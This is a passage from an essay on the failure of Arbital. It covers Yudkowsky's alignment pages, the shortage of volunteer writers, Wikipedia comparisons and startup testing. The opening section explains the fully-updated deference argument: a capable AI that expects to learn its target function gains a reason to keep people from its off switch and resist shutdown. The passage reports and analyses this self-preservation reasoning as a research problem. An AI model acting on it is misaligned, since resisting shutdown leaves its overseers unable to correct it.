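With only the first four options, the AI shuts down, but even this depends on what U₂ and U₃ measure. If U₂ counted paperclips and U₃ counted staples, a universe with half of each would probably score better than anything people would do, so the AI would not defer to them.

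Yudkowsky then adds the option in the last row. The figure of 95 rests on the assumption that the AI would identify the right function 95 per cent of the time after studying people. Any chance above 70 per cent would beat shutting down, and the AI's chance starts at 50 per cent. If the AI can foresee that it will learn, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch even before it finishes learning.

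People would have little to fear from an AI that ended up with their true values, since by those values it would do better than they could. The danger is that all the scores in the table come from the AI's own candidate functions, and none of these may match V. In that case the AI will learn its target perfectly and still be wrong, and people may be reaching for the switch for a reason that its candidates cannot represent. Yudkowsky calls this final target T, as he does in "Goodhart's Curse". He wrote that, as of 2017, nobody had formally proposed a way to make T equal V that others had not immediately shot down. A reader who thinks this problem is soluble has much less reason to worry about the last row of the table.

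He also tries to rescue the hope by making the AI believe that it cannot learn the answer. Each version removes something that deference needs:

- If people's behaviour depends on which function is right, the AI can learn by watching them.
- If people would behave in the same way whichever function was right, and the result would be fairly good under all of them, the AI could probably find something that was better still under all of them.
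- If nothing the AI could observe would settle the matter, it would simply optimise a fixed average of the functions, exactly as if it had never been uncertain.

He wants an AI that expects its own conclusion to be wrong even after accounting for all the evidence, including the fact that people want to switch it off. He does not know how to build one. The closest parallel he offers is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death tells a person that whichever city they choose will be the wrong one.

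The argument is strongest for very capable systems, as Yudkowsky intended. In the table, the AI loses no points by resisting. If it lost 20 points to a struggle over the switch, or to mistakes made while learning, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of identifying the right function before resisting became the better choice. That might well be enough to make a weak system defer, but a superintelligent one might expect to win the struggle with little loss and learn quickly.

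Arbital's page on deference is much harder to read than the one on Goodhart's Curse. It draws on more than a dozen ideas with their own pages, including the shutdown problem, instrumental pressure, ideal targets and coherent extrapolated volition. The last is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, called the page "imposing-looking" in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and admitted that he had struggled for a long time to understand it. He presented it as MIRI's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, whose approach relies on AI systems being uncertain about human preferences. He retold the argument with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour,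 but this gives it no reason to reconsider the paperclips. Arbital had invented lenses for easier versions like this one, but Alexander published his on his own blog, more than four years after the company closed.

### Form, voice and the second editor

The two pages are typical. Each names a problem, states it in a sentence or two and then works through the replies a clever reader might make. The names let a researcher who objects to a proposal link to "nearest unblocked strategy" instead of explaining the idea again, and someone who has never heard of it can hover over the greenlink for an explanation. Concrete and often funny examples make the abstract parts easier to remember. Yudkowsky is also usually frank about gaps. In "Goodhart's Curse", he says that one of his explanations is only a way to "handwave".

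But these pages would be hard for anyone else to edit. A Wikipedia editor who doubts a sentence can look for a published source. Yudkowsky cites very little. In "Goodhart's Curse" he mentions "the proposers of the Optimizer's Curse" without naming them, and many of the claims about AI rest only on his own reasoning. To correct such a claim, an editor has to find a fault in the argument and then persuade Yudkowsky, or else guess what he would have written.

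The pages' voice adds to the difficulty. The summary of *Patch resistance* in Arbital's tree reads "One does not simply solve the value alignment problem", and Soares's page *Corrigibility* includes the line "I can't let you do that, Dave". A paragraph in neutral encyclopedic prose would look out of place beside these. When the LessWrong team took over the pages, it warned in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it would set a higher bar for edits to good pages written in a "single author" voice.

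The links help readers, but they also make the pages harder to edit separately. V, U and T have the same meanings in both of the pages described above, so an editor who improved the definition of T in one would have to check the other, and probably *Moral uncertainty* and *Ideal target* too. Few people besides Yudkowsky knew the whole structure well enough to do that confidently.

The unfinished pages should have been easier to work on. One title, *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, is a request for help, and the whole summary of *AI arms races* is "AI arms races are bad". But filling these gaps required new ideas about alignment or a view on arms races that fit with the other pages. Simple errors sometimes went uncorrected too. The Deep Blue page's summary still has the program winning the world championship from Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue lost that year's match and won the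 rematch in 1997, and neither match was for the title.

Some readers did have substantial things to add. Under Arbital's page on Goodhart's Curse, one wrote that he and Drake Thomas believed they had made progress on the missing conditions, and linked to the work. Another argued at length that the curse is largely the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to fool a neural network. Both contributions stayed in the comments, and LessWrong's copy of *Goodhart's Curse* still says that nobody has set out the conditions convincingly.

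## The view that almost nobody will write explanations for free

The alignment pages were hard for outsiders to edit because they depended on Yudkowsky's voice and his own interlinked definitions. The mathematics pages did not have these problems, since plenty of people understand groups and logarithms and can settle most disagreements about them by checking a textbook. Arbital still could not find enough people to write about them. Andreev concluded that almost nobody will write explanations for free, even if they want them to exist.

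Andreev took some time to reach this view. When the team told people in 2016 about a site for intuitive explanations of mathematics, people responded warmly, but they were looking forward to reading the explanations. Many of them could have written one, but almost none did. The same thing happened when the company turned to debate. In a reply under *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev recalled that people loved the description of a debate platform but were imagining "someone else writing all the content", while they would read some of it and perhaps leave a comment or two.

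Andreev didn't blame people for not writing explanations for free, because he wasn't willing to do it either. He hesitated to call it a problem, because that felt like calling gravity a problem. If he was right, no new feature would have saved the site, and his later decision to build a tool for people who already blogged made sense.

Andreev's best evidence is that even enthusiastic people contributed little. For the debate version, the team approached people who were excited about the platform and already spent a lot of time blogging or arguing online. They did little, and Andreev reasoned that less enthusiastic people would have done even less. Arbital's *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds* had announced that the site's first users were mostly AI safety researchers, including some from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had a professional interest in the subject,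 yet the staff at MIRI took many months to start using the site.

A commenter under *Arbital postmortem* had learnt the same lesson from a site for student reviews of colleges. He had expected about half of his more distant acquaintances to spend 10 or 15 minutes describing their college as a favour to him, but was completely wrong. Andreev replied that he had felt exactly the same way.

### What the volunteers produced

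The team tried to recruit writers by contacting some forums and many individuals, and Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook. In 2016 it held a writing party with snacks and mathematical jokes. Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* thanks four guests by username, along with "a few other folks", and promises more parties, but Andreev mentions only one party in his account. In *Contributing to Arbital*, Bruylant (2016) asked for contributions of any size, from a request for a missing topic to an explanation several pages long.

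Arbital also had projects, in which several editors would agree on an outline and fill in one small area of mathematics together. A senior editor first checked that active editors wanted the project and could finish it. Arbital's surviving page index lists outlines for two projects, one on complex numbers and one on universal properties, an idea from abstract algebra. It lists nothing under featured, ongoing or completed projects. The index may have missed some, since editors marked at least one of these stages with a tag, but nothing in it suggests that projects raised output much.

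At the peak, about a dozen regulars each wrote a few pages a week. They enjoyed the company in the contributors' Slack channel and wanted explanations for themselves and their friends. *By Likes*, Arbital's index of pages that users had liked, includes ten by Adele Lopez on vectors, geometric algebra and related subjects, and several by Patrick Stevens, mostly on group theory. In a blog post titled *Arbital*, another volunteer praised other contributors' feedback and promised to keep posting lecture notes on the site after each class.

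This was a lot of unpaid work for such a small group. Andreev estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, or two to three hours a page. At that rate, someone who wrote three pages a week would have spent six to ten hours on them, and a dozen people would have spent 72 to 120 hours, as much as two or three full-time employees. The true figure was probably lower, because many of the pages were short definitions. But Arbital's volunteers were productive, and its difficulty was finding more of them.

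Andreev nevertheless thought things moved "way too slow". He was comparing the output with what a new Wikipedia would need. A dozen people could have kept a good group blog going but could not cover mathematics at several levels of difficulty.

### Writers without readers

Andreev later described Arbital as a two-sided marketplace. It needed both writers, who wanted readers, and readers, who wanted good, finished pages. A new site has neither readers nor finished pages, so each group has a reason to wait for the other.

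A new writer on Arbital could expect fewer readers than the site's daily total of 50 to 200, because most of those readers came through the redirect from Yudkowsky's older Bayes essay. On a day with 100 readers, fewer than 50 would have come for all the other pages combined. Someone who had spent ten hours explaining quotient groups might have waited days for a reader.

Specialised mathematics certainly had an audience. Subwiki's *List of subject wikis* records 931,796 page views in 2016 for Groupprops, a wiki about group theory, or roughly 2,500 a day. One person may open many pages, but the difference from Arbital is large. Groupprops was nearly ten years old by then and has more than 7,200 pages. Unlike Arbital's readers, its readers could expect to find the page they wanted.

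Andreev later thought the solution was to recruit people who already had blogs and get them to bring their readers along. Someone would have had to work full-time on finding these people and talking to them. Nobody on the team had experience with that work or liked it, and Andreev admitted that he preferred writing code.

### Why the showcase guides settled nothing

The team also tried to publish guides good enough to attract readers and make other writers want to imitate them. Yudkowsky wrote one on Bayes' rule, and Soares followed with one on logarithms. The team hoped that publishing such guides often would slowly build an audience. But guides this good took a great deal of time to write, and Andreev thought very few people were both able to write them and free to do so without pay.

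Readers liked the Bayes guide. In Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, the team reported the results of a short survey at the end of it:

- 77 per cent wanted to learn other topics in a similar way.
- 45 per cent would definitely send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule, and another 45 per cent probably would.
- 62 per cent said that they understood Arbital's core features by the end, and 15 per cent said that they did not.

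People who had given up halfway would not have seen the survey, so these figures are probably too favorable. It is also unclear what readers had enjoyed, because "in a similar way" could refer to having a path chosen for them or to having Yudkowsky explain the material.

To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the writer, the team needed either the same text in a plainer format or a full Arbital path by a less gifted writer, and it had neither. Yudkowsky's older Bayes essay had no paths, but it was a different text. The volunteers were less well known, but most of their pages did not belong to a polished guide. Soares's guide added a second author, but he was also an unusually good explainer and came from the same institute. The source of the traffic made the effects even harder to separate, because people who followed a link from one Yudkowsky essay to another had shown mainly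 that they wanted to read Yudkowsky. The team could have tested the format fairly easily by showing half of them the same pages in a fixed order, without the questionnaire, and comparing how many in each group finished.

At least one reader liked the idea but disliked the format. In *Examples first* (2017), the blogger drossbucket, who enjoyed mathematics, called the questionnaire clunky and compared the branching paths through Bayes' theorem to a Choose Your Own Adventure book. Drossbucket could usually tell by looking at an explanation whether it was at the right level, and would have picked the beginners' version, although the questionnaire was supposed to steer people who were good at mathematics elsewhere. Drossbucket wanted the site to offer several styles of explanation at each level, all in one place. One reader's taste is weak evidence, but a site like that would have needed even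 more writers for every topic.

### What it would have cost to pay

If people won't write for free, the obvious alternative is to pay them. Andreev said that the team had considered it and decided that it was "not scalable", given the ten hours that a good explanation takes. The arithmetic supports him. Assume a rate of $30 an hour, which is not a figure from the team:

1,000 explanations × 10 hours × $30 = $300,000.

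Spending that much would have used up the company's only reported funding round and left nothing for engineers or servers. It would have bought between 3,000 and 5,000 pages, fewer than Groupprops has on group theory and closely related topics alone. Good mathematicians might well have asked for more than $30, and someone would also have had to edit the pages and keep them current.

But the reader who raised the question under *What's up with Arbital?* had something smaller in mind. Arbital would ask possible writers which subjects they themselves wanted to read about, and pay for explanations of the most popular ones. These pages would attract a first group of unpaid writers, whose work would attract others, and the company could pay again whenever contributions dried up. At the same assumed rate, a scheme like this would have been affordable:

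| Explanations | Hours | Cost | Share of the $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | $9,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | $30,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $300,000 | 100% |

A hundred explanations would have filled 300 to 500 pages, at least ten times the 30 or so pages that the team spent months adjusting. The reader also suggested a contest with a cash prize, which would have had a fixed cost and let the team choose the best entries.

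The team tried neither. It is hard to guess whether seed payments would have worked, and other wikis that paid their editors are only a rough guide. A wiki that depends on such payments is not self-sustaining, so the test would have been whether people kept writing after the payments stopped. If they had all left, Andreev would have had much stronger evidence for his view than he got from a dozen volunteers and one party. The timing was also bad, since the company dropped mathematics within months of raising the money.

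The same reader suggested that people could trade explanations without money. Someone who can explain game theory may want to learn complex analysis, someone who can explain complex analysis may want to learn music theory, and a music theorist may want to learn game theory. Arbital could approach all three at once, much as hospitals arrange chains of organ donors. Andreev doubted the idea because he had never seen a barter system of this kind succeed.

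### How far the evidence goes

Several readers thought Andreev had given up on finding volunteers before asking enough people. He partly agreed, saying the team had contacted many people about mathematics, though not through LessWrong, and only a few about the debate version, because it had not decided what it wanted them to do. Others complained that they had tried to join and could not. When one reader offered to start slowly on set theory and analysis if somebody persuaded them, Andreev answered, "I'm not into persuading people." By then he had moved on to the blogging platform.

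Not many people seem to have read the invitation to write, either. Arbital's front description said the team's top priority was to build a community of people who love helping others learn. It cited Wikipedia and MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer one another's research questions, as proof that such communities work. The page had 2,591 views in about four and a half years, fewer than two a day, according to Arbital's stored data, which run to September 2019. Of the 25 people who liked it, five had helped to build or run the site. The counter may have missed some visitors, but even several times as many would be a small audience for a site meant to rival Wikipedia.

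A wiki can succeed even if a very small share of its visitors volunteer. If one visitor in a thousand becomes a regular writer, 10,000 visitors yield ten writers and a million yield a thousand. A commenter under *Arbital postmortem* guessed that Wikipedia relies on a relatively small number of people with unusual motives. Andreev's view that almost nobody will write explanations for free may therefore be true of Wikipedia too, and it cannot by itself explain why Wikipedia filled up and Arbital did not.

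Andreev answered that Wikipedia was among the first sites of its kind, and that a page of facts was easier to write than a good explanation. He added that contributors to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, need only a few minutes at a time, and that its well-known founders could bring in the first users. One reader objected that working something out from first principles can be easier than finding the citations Wikipedia requires, and that Yudkowsky was also well known, at least among the people Arbital most needed. Andreev's point about effort seems the stronger one, since even a very short Wikipedia article is immediately useful.

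Andreev was also less pessimistic than the comparison with gravity suggests. In the same discussion, he said that the team had not considered mathematics hopeless and still had many ideas to try when it stopped. He said he would be "pretty optimistic" about another explanation site if its founders had a good strategy for finding writers. In his postmortem, he partly blamed social media for taking up people's free time. He thought most people with 15 spare minutes would rather spend them on Facebook than on creating claims for a blog post. The options people have for their spare time could change again.

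By January 2018 the relaunched LessWrong was active, with people writing for it unpaid, and Andreev called this "some evidence against my claim". He still thought that most people would not put in the extra work of building detailed models with explicit claims, especially when they had to do it with others. One of the people invited to write about mathematics in 2016 commented that they had said they would think about it and then made only a few minor edits. Andreev took this comment as further evidence that collaborative explanation was "just not a thing that can easily work".

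LessWrong posts are weak evidence about this narrower claim, because each has its own author and can stand alone. But Andreev added that people were especially reluctant when their name was not attached to the work, and the people who run the site decide whether a writer's name appears on a page.

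## The view that writers lacked credit, readers and a community

Many people write explanations without pay on sites that suit them. Qiaochu Yuan made only a few minor edits after Arbital invited him to write about mathematics, but he also answered questions on Math StackExchange and found writing there "if anything too easy and addictive". In a comment on *Arbital postmortem*, he explained why he would write for Math StackExchange but not for Arbital. If his reasons were common, Arbital was short of writers because of the work it required and what they got in return, and a different site might have found more of them.

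### What Yuan got from answering questions

When Yuan answers a real person's question on Math StackExchange, he soon gets upvotes or a comment thanking him for a clear explanation. He knows he has helped somebody, and other people can see it too. He also gets his topic from the question, whereas having to pick one himself was part of what kept him from writing posts on the relaunched LessWrong. He can then write for whatever the questioner seems most confused about.

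He expected writing an Arbital page to be too much like writing a Wikipedia article, which had never appealed to him, though he no longer remembered how accurate this impression was. He would have had to choose a topic and write for readers he could not picture, without finding out whom he had helped or getting credit for it.

Andreev had noticed some of this before Yuan wrote. In *What's up with Arbital?*, he said that answering a question is quick and brings "instant credit", while writing a wiki explanation takes a long time and brings little credit. He also agreed with a reader of the postmortem who suspected that bloggers mainly want prestige. The two men therefore agreed on most of the facts, but Andreev thought people were generally unwilling to write, whereas Yuan's own case shows that the same person may write a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the task.

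Arbital already had some of what Yuan wanted. Readers could ask questions, and their likes appeared under their own names, so writers could see who had appreciated their work. But the site had so few readers that hardly anyone asked for anything. Yuan could have picked a topic from the list of most-wanted pages, but would still not have had a particular person waiting for the answer.

Yuan had not told the team any of this in 2016. He said he had been worse then at noticing what dissatisfied him, and had felt mild social pressure to sound enthusiastic. This weakens what Andreev inferred from the idea's warm reception, because some people may have praised it out of politeness even though the site did not suit them. But Yuan was reconstructing his motives about two years later, and he was one of many people the team had approached.

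### Why a lesson is harder to share out than an encyclopedia entry

Another reader asked how Wikipedia could work if Yuan was right, since its writers face many of the same problems. The reader wondered whether the difference was that Arbital's pages came in sequences.

Someone who knows when a bridge opened can add the year to an encyclopedia entry without reading the rest of it, and another editor can correct the year without changing anything else. But an explanation has to start from what the reader already understands, and when it is part of a sequence, what the reader understands depends on the earlier pages.

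Suppose one volunteer explains the derivative as the slope of a curve, and another uses three connected gears to explain the chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function applied to another. If the second gear turns three times as fast as the first, and the third twice as fast as the second, the third turns six times as fast as the first. Both pages are correct, but a reader coming from the first page has not learnt that a derivative is also a rate, so the gears seem unrelated. To fix this, somebody must decide what readers know when they reach the second page and change one of the pages to fit.

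Alternative pages, which Arbital was meant to have for every step, make this harder. If a sequence has five steps and two interchangeable pages for each, readers can reach the last step by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 routes, and whoever writes a page for that step has to make sense to readers from all of them. With three pages for each step, there are 81 routes. The writer can ignore the differences between routes only if someone has planned the whole sequence and the writers have agreed on what each step will teach, in which notation and with which examples.

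Yuan saw two ways to contribute and disliked both. If he wrote a few pages of a sequence, readers might not understand him because of a page he had never checked, and he would have to follow other people's approach even where he thought he had a better one. If he wrote most of the sequence himself, he would have to keep every earlier page in mind while imagining how different kinds of readers would take the next. He was not willing to do that casually. It would have felt different, he wrote, if someone had asked him to explain logarithms to Alice, then Bob, then Charlie, because that would have been like answering a series of related questions.

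Arbital's lenses dealt with part of his first objection, since a writer with a better approach could add a version of a page without changing the existing one. A reply under *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* defends lenses on the grounds that whoever wrote a page on an ordinary wiki is attached to it and argues for undoing a rewrite. But while this freedom makes a page more attractive to write, the new version is harder to use in a sequence, because the next page may rely on the old examples.

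A small group that agrees on who its readers are can put pages in order. Arbital's alignment pages had no set reading order, and according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the LessWrong team later chose about twenty and arranged them, guided by its own taste and by paid test readers. But the pages were already finished and mostly by one author, so this was much easier than coordinating volunteers who are still writing.

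### What kept people editing Czech Wikipedia

Jan Kulveit thought Arbital had overlooked that people may take on work that is hard to divide if they enjoy the company of other contributors and gain something by staying. He was the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia, registered its domain, served as an administrator and on its arbitration committee, and was a founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter, the local association of Wikipedia's supporters. He later followed attempts to compete with Wikipedia, such as Google's Knol, and expected all of them to fail. According to MIT Media Lab's *Benjamin Mako Hill Thesis Defense* (2013), the vast majority of attempts to get volunteers to produce something together online never attract even a second contributor, so Arbital did better than most by having a dozen regulars.

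In a comment on the postmortem, Kulveit said that most of Wikipedia was written by a dedicated community with hierarchies, social rewards and the chance of gaining power. He called the idea that a random crowd of visitors had written it "complete nonsense". Most of these volunteers have some altruistic wish to collect human knowledge, he said, but what keeps them going from day to day is working with other dedicated people, getting feedback and seeing others improve on their edits. Even some kinds of conflict help. Good editors also gain standing in the community, and with it responsibility and official roles. Kulveit thought this power was not trivial and compared it to Google's control over the first page of search results, though he thought Wikipedia had less influence.

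Such a community has to be designed. Much of Kulveit's early work was translating documents about norms and setting up procedures for feedback and settling disputes. He wanted good work to encourage more good work, editors not to attack one another, and influence to go to people who had earned it. He distinguished this design work from attracting users, and saw an "almost complete lack" of such design in Andreev's account.

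Andreev replied that Bruylant had done some of this work, but he agreed with Kulveit overall. Arbital's regulars could earn wider editing rights, but these were not worth much on a site with so few readers. The team had three engineers working on the software but only Bruylant, part time, looking after the writers.

The first Czech editors cannot have joined for power over a famous encyclopedia either, because theirs was not famous yet. According to an interview on the Esperanto Language Blog, the founder of the Czech Wikipedia left the work to newcomers and turned to the Esperanto version. When they reminded him that he was still an administrator but was not doing the job, he resigned. So people cared who held which post even on a small wiki. The Czech editors also had a model to copy, as Kulveit's translations show, while Arbital had to work out rules for a new kind of page.

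The evidence that writers need readers and company is firmer. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that after China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, contributors elsewhere, who could still edit it, wrote 42.8 per cent less on average. Economists had generally expected the opposite, because people in a smaller group cannot leave the work to so many others. According to *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, a blog post about the study, the drop was associated with having lost collaborators to the block and with having a user or talk page, where editors introduce themselves and talk to one another. In CBS News' *How Chinese Wikipedia Proved that Benefits, Not Size, Matter*, Zhu suggested that contributors may enjoy dealing with others and find their work more meaningful when it has a broader audience.

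The block removed readers and fellow editors at the same time, so the result does not separate their effects. It also concerns people who were already contributing. It helps explain why volunteers on a little-read site might become discouraged, but not how Arbital could have attracted its first thousand readers.

### Why Wikipedia filled up without bylines

Wikipedia gives its writers almost no visible credit, since its articles carry no bylines and few readers look through the edit history. *Can History Be Open Source?* describes a historical work with no owners and many anonymous authors as "almost unimaginable" to professional historians. Arbital sought writers among researchers and people with mathematical training, who may well have felt the same. Wikipedia still found enough writers who did not mind the lack of credit.

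Readers of the postmortem suggested several reasons for this, and research on Wikipedia's early rivals helps to judge them. *Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2011) used archives and interviews with the founders to compare eight attempts to create an online encyclopedia with volunteers. Copyright Evidence's *Hill (2013)*, a summary of the later paper, reports that the material comprised 11 interviews and 3,000 pages of documents.

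One reader guessed that Wikipedia benefited from starting when people had fewer other places to write. This may have given it an advantage over a site founded in 2015, but several rivals started before Wikipedia did in 2001, and Interpedia failed despite its early start. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report on a talk by Hill, dates Interpedia to 1993, Everything2 to 1998 and h2g2 to 1999.

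Hill's findings fit better with the explanation that Wikipedia made a first edit easy. A visitor could change a sentence immediately and never return, and many such small additions grew into articles. In a comment on *What's up with Arbital?*, a reader who had worked on Citizendium, a failed encyclopedia project, also thought that openness was the key difference. When somebody shared an Arbital post on Facebook, this reader replied there because Arbital showed no comment box. By default, readers could only propose a comment, which the post's author then had to approve. Andreev explained that the team had worried about trolls, "somewhat prematurely". Some pages also took up to 30 seconds to load.

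Another reader mentioned the urge to correct something that is wrong on the internet. A wrong date provokes this urge, but a dull or confusing explanation may contain no single error to fix. Mistakes also need readers to notice them. If one reader in 500 corrected a mistake, the correction would take a day on average on a page with 500 readers a day, and 100 days on a page with five.

An early Wikipedia contributor remembered writing mostly about video games, to promote them. Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and citations were much looser then, and the contributor doubted that the project would have got far under the current rules. Arbital, by contrast, held new mathematics pages for review when it still had few pages to protect.

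Hill even found that the lack of bylines helped. "Low textual ownership resulted in more collaboration", he said, and Nieman Lab suggests that people may have felt less pressure to write something outstanding. Hill and Yuan were describing contributions of very different sizes, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. An answer on Math StackExchange is a complete piece by one author, who gets the votes for it. An edit to Wikipedia may be a single sentence, and few people need much reward for that. Writing for Arbital took as much work as a long blog post, and the writer was then expected to share control of the result. Kulveit's account reduces the conflict further, because the Wikipedians he describes get credit from one another. Still, Wikipedia was the one great success among the eight cases, so almost anything peculiar to it can look like a cause, and Hill presented his findings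 as propositions he hoped to test.

A later experiment gives little support to the idea that recognition alone would have brought in experts. For *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2024), Chen, Farzan and colleagues invited experts to contribute to Wikipedia. Forty-five per cent said they were willing, rising to 51 per cent when the invitation indicated that an article matched their expertise. None of the changes to the invitation, including the offer of recognition, had a significant effect on what the experts contributed. They wrote longer and better comments when the article was close to their field or already long. The experiment gives more support to Yuan's preference for a task that fitted him than to his liking for thanks.

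LessWrong also once tried to reward wiki contributors by letting users vote on individual changes to pages, but its team reported in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that this "didn't quite work out". The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed signed entries, though a participant in the *Multiuser wiki* discussion doubted that listing wiki pages on their creators' profiles would bring them attention.

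Hill also found that, of the eight projects, only Wikipedia did not build its own software. Its founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, could spend their time asking people for articles, while founders elsewhere concentrated on the platform. One of those other founders had assumed that "content was the community's job. But there was no community." Andreev similarly later thought that in 2016 his team should have stopped most development and looked for users. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. Replying to a complaint about incentives, he said that he had designed a solution from the start and that the team had not built it in time.

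## The dispute over whether Arbital was unfinished or untested

Yudkowsky expanded on this defence in another comment on *Arbital postmortem*. He said that his vision for the site included incentives to write, but the project ran out of time before the team built them. He also said he had told the team that he didn't expect any of the versions they did build to attract lots of users. If he was right, the shortage of writers shows only that a partly built site failed.

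Critics in the same discussion thought the team had put far too much effort into learning something simple. Every version of Arbital depended on people writing for it, and the team could have found out whether they would before building any software. Both sides accepted that few people had a proper chance to use the site. Yudkowsky thought it had not been ready for users, while his critics thought the team should have looked for them much sooner.

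One reader sided with Yudkowsky and adapted G. K. Chesterton's remark about Christianity, writing that Arbital "has not been tried and found wanting", but that people had found it difficult to make and left it untried.

### What the rewards would have been

Two readers asked Yudkowsky to describe his incentives, and one would have settled for a link to a rough draft, but neither got an answer in the thread. The details were presumably in the 55-page description he wrote in 2015, which Andreev thought he might edit and publish some day. Arbital's documentation index has pages on likes, marks and subscriptions, but none on karma and none resembling that description.

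The company's nearest published plan is *fixing online discussion*, which Andreev wrote as alexei in January 2016. He promised a system of karma and "dominion", which seems to mean authority within a subject. He thought such systems had worked reasonably well on Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, but he saw two flaws in its voting. Readers could only vote an answer up, vote it down or do nothing, and every vote counted the same, although most votes came from the people who were easiest to please. Someone who votes for 50 answers a week has ten times as much influence as someone who votes only for the best five.

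Andreev wrote that the team had "concrete plans" to fix both flaws. Expert users would have more influence in their own fields, and the best content would be easier to find, but he did not say how the team would achieve this. The plans also dealt more with judging contributions than with attracting them.

Arbital's page of community suggestions has more specific ideas. Reviewers could easily thank an editor while checking an edit, and could earn achievements for doing a lot of careful checking. The model was Wikipedia, whose editors award one another badges called barnstars. These ideas might have helped keep existing contributors, but nothing on the page connects the ideas with Yudkowsky's design.

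Arbital's five-stage plan put explanations first, rating fourth and karma fifth. The explanations stage needed writers straight away, so the site had to recruit them before it had the features meant to reward them. One reader found it curious that the team had put these features off for years. Another pointed out that the company had found time to change direction, and suspected that the real trouble was agreeing on a common vision.

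Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he no longer controlled the product when the team turned to discussion and then to blogging. But he had controlled it for about a year and a half before then, while Andreev built private areas for groups and a question system that almost nobody used. Andreev thought that neither he nor Yudkowsky was good at setting priorities, and that they could have worked about 25 per cent faster if they had been. That would have saved between three and four months out of 18.

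A saving of that size would not have let the team come close to finishing the design. If the 15 per cent that Andreev thought the team had built took 18 months, the whole would have taken ten years at the same pace. Two more engineers had joined towards the end, so the pace might have risen, but the money raised in August 2016 was expected to last only about a year. The company therefore could not have tested the complete design, though it might have been able to test the rewards alone if it had built them first.

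### The argument over the minimum viable product

Since 2015, Andreev and Yudkowsky had disagreed about when to involve users. Andreev wanted to build a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that can show whether people want it. He expected to write code for a few months and then show the result to potential users. As he understood more of the vision, that date kept moving back, though the product always seemed to be a month or two away.

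Yudkowsky argued that he and Andreev had to build the best available tool for one workflow, meaning a whole job that somebody would do with it. He thought users did not know what they wanted and could not give useful feedback until they had used the product. In his view, he could tell whether they were building it correctly, and they could bring in users as soon as it was ready. Andreev found the argument sensible but still felt that they were "flying blind".

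Around April 2015, Andreev showed some people what he had built so far, but there was little to see, so he mostly explained the idea. They said it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them. Andreev blamed the difficulty of explaining so many connected parts. He may have been right, but people who understood the idea and did not want it could have given the same answer. One critic was struck that the team had collected evidence of low demand and then neither trusted it nor looked for more.

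Yudkowsky later used the disagreement in a dialogue about startups in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about when people can reasonably trust their own judgement over the accepted view. Andreev identified himself as the first startup founder in the dialogue. A reader with startup experience loved the book but thought the dialogue was by far its weakest part, because Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of a minimum viable product. The reader argued that founders need to identify their assumptions and test each one quickly, often by faking large parts of the product. They do not need to show a complete workflow, or even build a product. In the reader's view, founders who do not know what they are assuming have even more reason to run quick experiments.

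Another reader, who was also working on a software startup, partly agreed with both sides. This reader thought a test was worth running only if a bad result would persuade the founder to stop, because otherwise the founder could always blame the missing features and carry on. Andreev's demonstration in April did not meet this standard, since Yudkowsky would have expected people to be unimpressed by a fragment. But Yudkowsky's own proposal was no easier to test, because the product was never "ready" enough for him to show that he could bring in users.

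Andreev eventually concluded that he should have tried a compromise in 2015, which was to draw every screen in detail, print the drawings and show them to potential users and to Yudkowsky. People could then have followed a whole workflow without waiting for him to program it, and he could have found out what Yudkowsky meant before building the wrong thing. He thought the drawings would have taken a month or two, but he had put them off because he disliked making them and the real product always seemed nearly finished.

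### Three cheap tests

The reader with startup experience suggested three ways of testing Arbital's assumptions:

1. Ask people to write explanations before building anything for them to write on.
2. Have Yudkowsky or somebody else write an explanation, and publish it on a simple website with all the reading features but no way to edit. The reader thought a week of coding by hand would be enough.
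3. Publish one guide and ask its readers to do something afterwards, such as sign up for a newsletter or donate.

The first test had to be a request for actual pages, because Yuan's polite enthusiasm shows how little it can mean when people say they would write. Another critic thought that asking them would have been enough. The team could have asked 30 people for one explanation each in a shared document. At ten hours apiece, that would have taken 300 hours of other people's time and almost none of Andreev's. If only two explanations had come in, he would have known in early 2015 that he had a problem.

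However, he would not have known the cause. Yudkowsky could have replied that the test left out everything he meant to add, since a shared document has no readers and earns its author no standing. Even so, a count of two out of 30 would have given the team some idea of how much difference the rewards had to make, and perhaps a reason to build them sooner.

The second test would have been practical for the guide to Bayes' rule. Somebody could have made a separate copy of each of its four paths, with the wording already adjusted, for a total of 24 fixed pages and an opening question. Even without a general system of requisites, this would have shown whether readers liked being sent along different paths. But it would not have shown whether anyone except Yudkowsky could write such a guide, which turned out to be the harder problem.

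Arbital came closest to the third test with its survey at the end of the Bayes guide. The reader's version of the test is better, because saying you would recommend a guide takes less commitment than giving money or an email address. The team did have a newsletter, and Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* asked people who wanted to join a writing party to sign up and tick a box. The team could easily have measured how far enthusiasm led to work by comparing the number of people who ticked the box with the number who later wrote a page.

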